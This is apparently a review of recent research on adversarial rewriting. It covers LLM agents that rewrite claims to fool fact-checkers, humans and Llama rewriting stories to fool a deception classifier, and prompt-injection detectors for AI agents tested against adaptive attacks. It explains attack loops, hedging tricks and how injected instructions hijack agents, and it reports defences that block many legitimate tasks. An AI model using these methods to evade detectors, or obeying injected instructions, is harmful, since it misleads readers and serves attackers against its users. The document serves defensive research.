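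TREPAT still needs the classifier's probabilities, which a platform doesn't show its users. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement so that platforms could use the tool for testing but attackers could not easily use it against them.

### Two agents and ten queries

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), Bethany, Choo and colleagues removed that requirement. Their attack receives only the target's true-or-false label for a claim and can query the target up to ten times. The targets are also more complex than a single classifier, because each one searches for evidence about a claim and then compares the claim with what it found.

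The attack uses two agents, both GPT-4o models with a fixed role. The first rewrites the claim following a set of instructions. Four automatic checks then test the result. Two use embeddings to measure its similarity to the original. In the other two, GPT-4o judges whether the central assertion is unchanged, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judges whether the text is fluent. A rewrite succeeds if it passes all four checks and the target gives the wrong answer. Otherwise, the second agent reads the record of all attempts so far and writes new instructions for the first. For example, the record may show that the last version strayed too far from the original, or that it was close enough but the target still classified it correctly.

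The researchers used 500 political claims that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had already rated. Three of the four target systems are modern. Verifact and ICL search Google and compare claims with evidence, Verifact using GPT-4o-mini and ICL using Qwen2-VL-72B. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, searches the live web. The fourth system, ClaimBuster, is older and looks for matching keywords. For word-level attacks, the table shows results for the best of four, which include TextFooler and CLARE. All figures are percentages, and after-attack accuracy is calculated from the other figures.

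| Target | Clean accuracy | Word-level attack success | Success of first agent alone | Success of both agents | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 86.20 | 1.16 | 14.55 | 19.95 | 69.0 |
| ICL | 71.20 | 3.90 | 20.11 | 30.35 | 49.6 |
| Verifact | 82.40 | 2.18 | 35.92 | 40.34 | 49.2 |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00 | 26.56 | 95.02 | 97.02 | 1.8 |

Attacking a claim cost 30 to 50 cents and took 45 to 90 seconds. Most successes came within the first four attempts. The second agent helped most against ICL, where it added 10 points, and least against ClaimBuster, where nearly any rewrite worked.

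ClaimBuster's 97.02% overstates how often the system was misled, because the researchers counted it as an error when the system reported that it didn't have enough information. This happens when a rewrite no longer shares enough keywords with the stored evidence. A platform that sends such cases to a human moderator would not have been fooled by them.

The reported averages imply that, even before the attack, each of the three modern targets recognised fewer than 40% of the true claims. About 85% of the claims in the collection are false, and only Sonar was more accurate than a system that called every claim false. The averages also imply that more than 90% of the claims each target classified correctly were false. The attack's success rates therefore mostly measure how often a false claim passed as true, which is what someone spreading it would want.

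*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported the same average success rate over the four targets, so the measurements were made no later than spring 2025. Both the attacker and the targets used models much less capable than those of late 2026.

### An uneven comparison with word-level attacks

The gap between 40.34% and 3.90% doesn't establish that rewriting is at least ten times as effective as swapping words, because the two kinds of attack worked under different conditions, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. The word-level attacks need probabilities, which the targets don't output, so the researchers ran them against a stand-in, a RoBERTa model trained on similar political claims, and then tried the results on the real targets. The two agents queried the real targets directly. Edits that fool one model often fail against another,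 as Jin and colleagues found with TextFooler, and the RoBERTa model was a poor substitute because it doesn't search for evidence, while the real targets do.

The limit of ten queries was a further obstacle for TextFooler. An average claim of 103 characters has about 17 words, so TextFooler would run out of queries while still ranking the words, before trying any synonyms.

The researchers try to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of direct access by pointing to the first agent, which still succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims against the modern targets when working alone. But that agent also had direct access, so its results can't separate the two effects. They show only that the second agent contributes a small part of the success. A fairer comparison would be with one of the existing word-level attacks that need only the target's label.

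Another missing control is submitting the same claim ten times unchanged. A system that searches the live web and then consults a language model may not always give the same answer, and the attack succeeds if just one of ten answers is wrong. Some of the successes might have happened with the original wording.

### Whether a hedged claim is the same claim

Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They used words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often, while the originals used more direct words such as "says" and "because". In a fact-checking task, these word changes can alter a claim's content, though the researchers treat them as a change of style.

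Suppose the claim "The governor closed forty schools" is false. "The governor reportedly closed forty schools" is true if a newspaper once reported it. "The governor might have closed some schools" is weaker still, and a fact-checker could reasonably decline to call it false. A detector that accepts either version is not necessarily wrong, but the attack still counts as a success if that version passes the attack's own checks.

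Those checks are weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same. GPT-4o judged its own rewrites, so it may have overlooked the same changes in meaning when judging as when writing. The embedding scores came from newer models than the Universal Sentence Encoder, but such scores have proved unreliable when most of a sentence is unchanged, as it is when a rewrite adds a one-word hedge. Three people judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, but only to set the thresholds for those scores, and nobody rated the texts that had fooled the targets. The 2025 version describes equivalence of meaning "as validated through human evaluation studies", but the 2026 version states that a human evaluation of the attack outputs has yet to be done.

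It is unclear how much this matters, because the researchers' comparison of word frequencies in the two sets of texts doesn't show how many rewrites contained a hedge or how many hedges altered the claim. If half of the successful rewrites had weakened the claim enough to change its correct label, the success rate against Verifact, not counting those, would be about 20%, which would still be a serious weakness.

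The distinction may hardly matter to the person spreading the story, because many readers will remember that the governor closed forty schools and forget the "reportedly". A hedged falsehood can be technically accurate and still mislead, and a system that only checks whether statements are true is not designed to catch it. A platform would have to decide whether to remove such posts at all, since responsible journalists also write "reportedly" when they aren't sure.

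### Simplifying the text first

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, lists defences that researchers have tried against rewritten misinformation, including recognising text that a language model wrote, adversarial training, and training classifiers to separate style from content. Bethany and colleagues tried a more direct method. Their successful rewrites were long and complicated, so they had GPT-4o simplify each one before it reached the target detector, with instructions to preserve the meaning and remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers.

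| Target | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35 | 10.57 | 65 |
| Verifact | 40.34 | 20.77 | 49 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 19.95 | 10.43 | 48 |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02 | 58.28 | 40 |

The results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the simplifier. Bethany and colleagues report no new attack on the combined system, although their own method could carry one out unchanged. It needs only a yes-or-no answer, so it could query the simplifier and the target together, and the second agent could find which rewrites still work after simplification. It might learn to use short, plain sentences whose wording leads the search to the wrong evidence. Yoo and Qi's retrained BERT handled old adversarial examples well but not new ones, and the simplifier may have the same weakness.

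Even the measured reduction may be partly due to how the rewrites were selected. Each one had fooled its target once, after up to ten attempts. If the targets' answers vary between runs, some rewrites would have failed on a second try even without simplification. Resubmitting them unchanged would show how many.

The defence may also harm honest posts, and the study doesn't report clean accuracy with the simplifier on. The simplifier is told to remove ambiguous qualifiers, which is risky because "The drug may cause liver damage" can be true when "The drug causes liver damage" is false. If it deletes the "may", the system will reject a careful statement because of a claim its author never made. The same deletion helps against attackers because it restores the stronger claim. A safer design would check both the original and simplified posts and send the post to a person when the results differ.

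The rewrites were also far more predictable to a language model than the originals, with an average perplexity between 73 and 111 compared with 207. A platform could treat low perplexity as a warning sign, but many honest people also use language models to polish their writing.

### People and language models rewriting lies

An experiment in May 2026 compared how well people and a language model could rewrite text to fool a classifier. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trained ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to tell true personal stories from invented ones. The classifier was right 78% of the time. They then recruited 330 people and gave each a story to rewrite so that the classifier would change its answer. The language model, Llama 3.3, made the same number of attempts.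 Both were told to preserve the meaning, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. Both could revise up to ten times and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each revision.

The researchers used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. After excluding inattentive participants and texts that broke the rules, they compared 223 human attacks with 278 by the model. In a separate test, they asked Llama to paraphrase each story once, without mentioning deception. The table shows attack success in per cent.

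| Goal | People | Llama, up to ten attempts | Llama, first attempt | Llama, plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7 | 90.6 | 53.8 | 35.4 |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

People did equally well at making true stories seem invented and invented stories seem true. They adjusted their language to the goal, for example by using more words about thinking to make a story seem invented and fewer to make it seem true. Llama made much the same changes whatever the goal. Its versions had more of the sensory detail that psychologists associate with real memories, and they were harder to read.

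The researchers suggest that language models lack a representation of how liars write, perhaps because companies train them to be honest. A simpler explanation is that this classifier may be more likely to label polished, dense prose as true, and Llama may write that way whenever it paraphrases. The last column of the table fits this explanation, though telling Llama to deceive clearly helped too. The experiment used only one classifier and one attacking model, so it can't show which explanation is right.

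To check whether the rewrites had kept the meaning, a further 349 people rated how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. Llama's versions scored as well as the originals, but the people's versions scored worse, so the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated ones. The summaries left out most of the details, so a rewrite could change several of them and still score well. This matters less here than in fact checking, because a story is invented if its events did not happen to the person telling it, and rewording cannot change that. A classifier that labels a rewritten lie as truthful has therefore made a real error, even if the rewriter altered a detail.

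The 35.4% figure is the most worrying one for anyone using such a classifier. If an insurance claimant asked a chatbot to tidy up an invented account, without meaning to evade detection, the new version would get past this classifier about one time in three, even though the original had looked clearly false.

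## Training a detector of malicious instructions on paraphrased attacks

Some malicious texts target AI agents rather than people. These agents are programs that use a language model to read emails or web pages and then act for a user. In a prompt injection attack, text that the agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it, for example by making it send money to the attacker. A classifier can screen the text first, but it fails if an attacker can evade it by rewording the instructions.

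Human judges had to decide whether edits to film reviews and political claims had kept the meaning. With malicious instructions, the agent's behaviour provides a test. The attack succeeds only if the agent does what the attacker wanted, so a paraphrase that has lost the instruction counts as a failure.

### How the detector uses context

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes CAD, a detector that labels each sentence of a text as harmless or malicious and removes the malicious ones before the agent reads the rest. Most earlier detectors judge the untrusted text alone, without context that could help them identify malicious instructions. For example, "Transfer the deposit to the account below" is ordinary in a rental contract if the user has asked the agent to pay the deposit, but suspicious in a restaurant review.

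CAD represents each sentence by two embeddings placed end to end. Let φ be the encoder that produces embeddings, q the user's request, s the whole text, s_j its sentence number j, and s∖s_j the text without that sentence. The two parts are

φ(s_j) and φ(q followed by s) − φ(q followed by s∖s_j).

A small neural network takes two sets of 1,024 numbers and outputs the probability that a sentence is malicious. The first set depends only on the sentence. The second measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of the request and the text together. The researchers trained only the network and left the encoder unchanged. In their tests, CAD added at most 5% to the agent's average running time.

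The researchers used a language model to write harmless documents, user requests and malicious instructions for the training data, then inserted each instruction between two randomly chosen sentences in a document. This gave 24,665 labelled examples. The researchers gave the model samples from AgentDojo, which they also used as a test benchmark. These samples included 5 of the 21 attack goals and 7 of the 57 user requests in the parts of AgentDojo they used, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test.

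### Fixed and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo sets agents simulated tasks, such as paying a bill, and plants malicious instructions in the texts they read. Liu and colleagues used its tasks in banking, travel and workplace messaging. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark, with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life and 560 cases that include an attack. Its texts also contain harmless instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. A detector that removes every instruction can do well on AgentDojo but stops the agent from completing tasks on AgentDyn. One older filter reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks that GPT-4o completed from 53% to zero.

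Both benchmarks come with a fixed attack that uses the same wording every time. For adaptive attacks, Liu and colleagues used *AutoDojo* (2026), a program that Ma and Vorobeychik had helped develop. AutoDojo revises each attack over six rounds in response to the defence.

The next table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Usefulness is the percentage of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Attack success is the percentage of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. It can be lower than the share of instructions the detector misses, because the agent may ignore an instruction that gets through.

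| Defence | AgentDojo: usefulness | AgentDojo: fixed attack success | AgentDojo: adaptive attack success | AgentDyn: usefulness | AgentDyn: fixed attack success | AgentDyn: adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 12.8 | 33.8 | 40.0 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Progent | 62.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
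| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 18.3 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

Like CAD, DataFilter and PIGuard screen text, while Progent and DRIFT restrict what the agent may do. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but let more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeed. A fixed attack tests only whether a defence stops one wording. The defence's developers can know that wording in advance, and a real attacker can change it.

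*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) said that resisting non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applied the same argument to prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences they tested.

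Fixed attacks can also make the agent itself look safer than it is. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models on the standard attack wordings. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, so they can't be used to test whether a defence helps that model. For the same reason, the figures for GPT-4o-mini should not be applied to newer agents.

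The adaptive figures are not a worst case either. Against the undefended agent, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded less often than the fixed attack on both benchmarks. An attacker can choose whichever works better, so the worst-case success rate against a defence is at least the higher of its two figures, and a longer search might find more effective attacks.

Context mattered mainly on AgentDyn; the differences on AgentDojo were small. On AgentDyn, usefulness fell from 36.7% to 28.3% when Liu and colleagues removed the user's request from CAD's input, and to 16.7% when they removed the surrounding sentences instead. Adaptive attacks succeeded slightly less often without context, but probably only because the detector removed so much text that the agent did less overall.

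### Shifted features and written paraphrases

Liu and colleagues then continued CAD's training on altered attacks, minimising

α × (loss on altered attacks) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples),

where α sets the weight of the altered attacks. They compared two ways of producing them.

Feature-space training alters the 2,048 numbers that represent a malicious sentence and never produces any text. It starts with a small random shift η, then moves every number one step in the direction that makes the detector's error grow. If x is the original list of numbers and g the gradient of the loss, the altered list is

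x′ = x + clip(η + 1.25ε × sign(g)).

Here sign(g) is +1 or −1 for each number, and "clip" limits each shift to at most ε. The researchers set ε separately for each of the two parts, at a quarter of the average size of its numbers. The method resembles FreeLB++ and takes very little compute, because the gradient passes only through the small network.

For paraphrase training, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrite each malicious instruction up to 21 times and told it to preserve the instruction's goal. This uses for defence the same skill that let language models disguise false claims. The researchers placed each paraphrase in the original document and recalculated the embeddings. They generated all the paraphrases before training, without looking for ones that fooled the detector, so this takes much less computation than running an adaptive attack during training.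 They don't report checking that the paraphrases were still malicious, so some may have taught the detector to remove harmless sentences.

The table gives percentages for GPT-4o-mini under adaptive attack, with usefulness again measured without attacks.

| Training | α | AgentDojo: usefulness | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: usefulness | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
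| No adversarial training | 0 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| Shifted features | 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| Paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Shifted features | 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Shifted features | 0.1 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Paraphrases | 0.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

With α at 0.01, either kind of training roughly halved attack success on AgentDojo. This is better evidence than most earlier tests of adversarial training, because the detector had not been trained on the attack used to test it. But where attacks are rare, the gain comes with many more unfinished tasks. If an agent handled 10,000 tasks like AgentDojo's and 100 were attacked, paraphrase training would prevent about four successful attacks and leave about 710 more tasks unfinished. That might be acceptable if each attack could empty a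 bank account, but it is hardly acceptable for an agent that only sorts email.

With α at 0.05, paraphrase training stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo. Usefulness fell by 16 points on AgentDojo and almost to zero on AgentDyn, though Liu and colleagues call the loss modest. With α at 0.1, the agent completed none of the AgentDyn tasks but still carried out 1.2% of the attackers' instructions.

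The loss of usefulness also depends on the kind of task. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, paraphrase training at α = 0.05 cut attack success from 5.6% to zero and left usefulness at 56%. On travel tasks, the same training reduced usefulness from 50% to 12%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing α separately for each use, with test tasks that resemble the real ones.

The two kinds of training gave nearly the same trade-off between security and usefulness, though training on paraphrases usually preserved slightly more usefulness. At 0.01 the difference in attack success is small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues infer that other methods from image research, including certified ones, might work here too. However, a certificate would cover only embeddings within a set distance of the original. They don't show that paraphrases stay within that distance, so the certificate might not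 cover the rewordings that matter.

They repeated the tests with two larger agents and describe the results as similar, but CAD compared less well with the defences that restrict the agent. With Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model from 2025, CAD had 62.0% usefulness and 16.1% adaptive attack success on AgentDojo. Progent did better on both, with 73.2% and 11.4%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DRIFT did better than CAD on both measures. Paraphrase training at 0.01 lowered attack success on Qwen to 10.2%, slightly below Progent's, but usefulness was only 59.0%.

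### The detection threshold

CAD removes a sentence if its probability of being malicious is above a threshold, normally 0.5. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also removes more legitimate text. The table shows this trade-off, in per cent, on AgentDyn without adversarial training. The figures for GPT-4o-mini at 0.25 and 0.75 are averages calculated from the results for the three kinds of task.

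| Threshold | Qwen3-235B: usefulness | Qwen3-235B: adaptive attack success | GPT-4o-mini: usefulness | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 20.5 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 31.7 | 23.4 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.75 | 48.3 | 25.1 | 23.3 | 10.3 |

For Qwen, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 increased usefulness by nearly 17 points and attack success by less than 2. Lowering it to 0.25 gave little extra protection. Paraphrase training at 0.01 gave more, cutting attack success to 13.2%, but usefulness fell to 23.3%.

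The results for GPT-4o-mini are odd. The detector should remove fewer sentences at 0.75 than at 0.5, yet usefulness fell by 13 points. Usefulness was also only about 27% after adversarial training with α at 0.001, which should hardly change the detector. The 36.7% may therefore be too high, even though Liu and colleagues report it as the average of four training runs. If it is, adversarial training reduces usefulness on AgentDyn by less than it appears to, and context also helps less than it appears to.

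Other detectors also block a lot of legitimate text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained, and none gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and false alarms on no more than 10% of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. One detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data blocked about a third of these prompts. Adding harmless texts that resembled attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar, specially written prompts, but left many on the public ones. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so false alarms should be rarer in everyday use.

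Better training can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) trained a small detector on pairs of web pages, one with an attack and one without. The detector wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on the page format, while GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 19% to 21%. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks on an agent from 16 to 4 in 64 cases, but the agent then completed 13 of 32 harmless tasks, down from 23. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks.

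### What paraphrase training leaves unprotected

Training on paraphrased attacks helps a detector recognise the same instruction in different words, but it helps much less with new kinds of attack. *TRACER* (2026), which trains language models to resist prompt injection, reports that its gains carried over to unseen paraphrases, but only for families of attack already in the training data. Training on paraphrases also doesn't prepare a detector for invisible characters, which normalisation handles better.

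Familiar attacks can still succeed. With Qwen on AgentDyn's daily-life tasks, 28% of adaptive attacks worked after paraphrase training at 0.01. Where the measured success rate is zero, the search for an attack may have stalled, as it did against overconfident classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested only English texts. CAD keeps or removes whole sentences, so it can't separate a malicious instruction from useful information in the same sentence.

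One alternative is to train the agent to check whether an action serves the user's request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) added this reasoning to a model already trained on attacks. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, but that of adaptive attacks fell only from 40.0% to 27.5%. *BrowseSafe++* found that some models obeyed malicious instructions while carrying out a task, even though they could identify the same instructions when asked to look for them.

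A separate detector avoids that problem when it removes the instruction before the agent reads it. The agent also needs limits on what it may do, such as those Progent imposes, in case the detector misses an instruction. Liu and colleagues note that CAD can work alongside any other defence, but they don't test any combinations.
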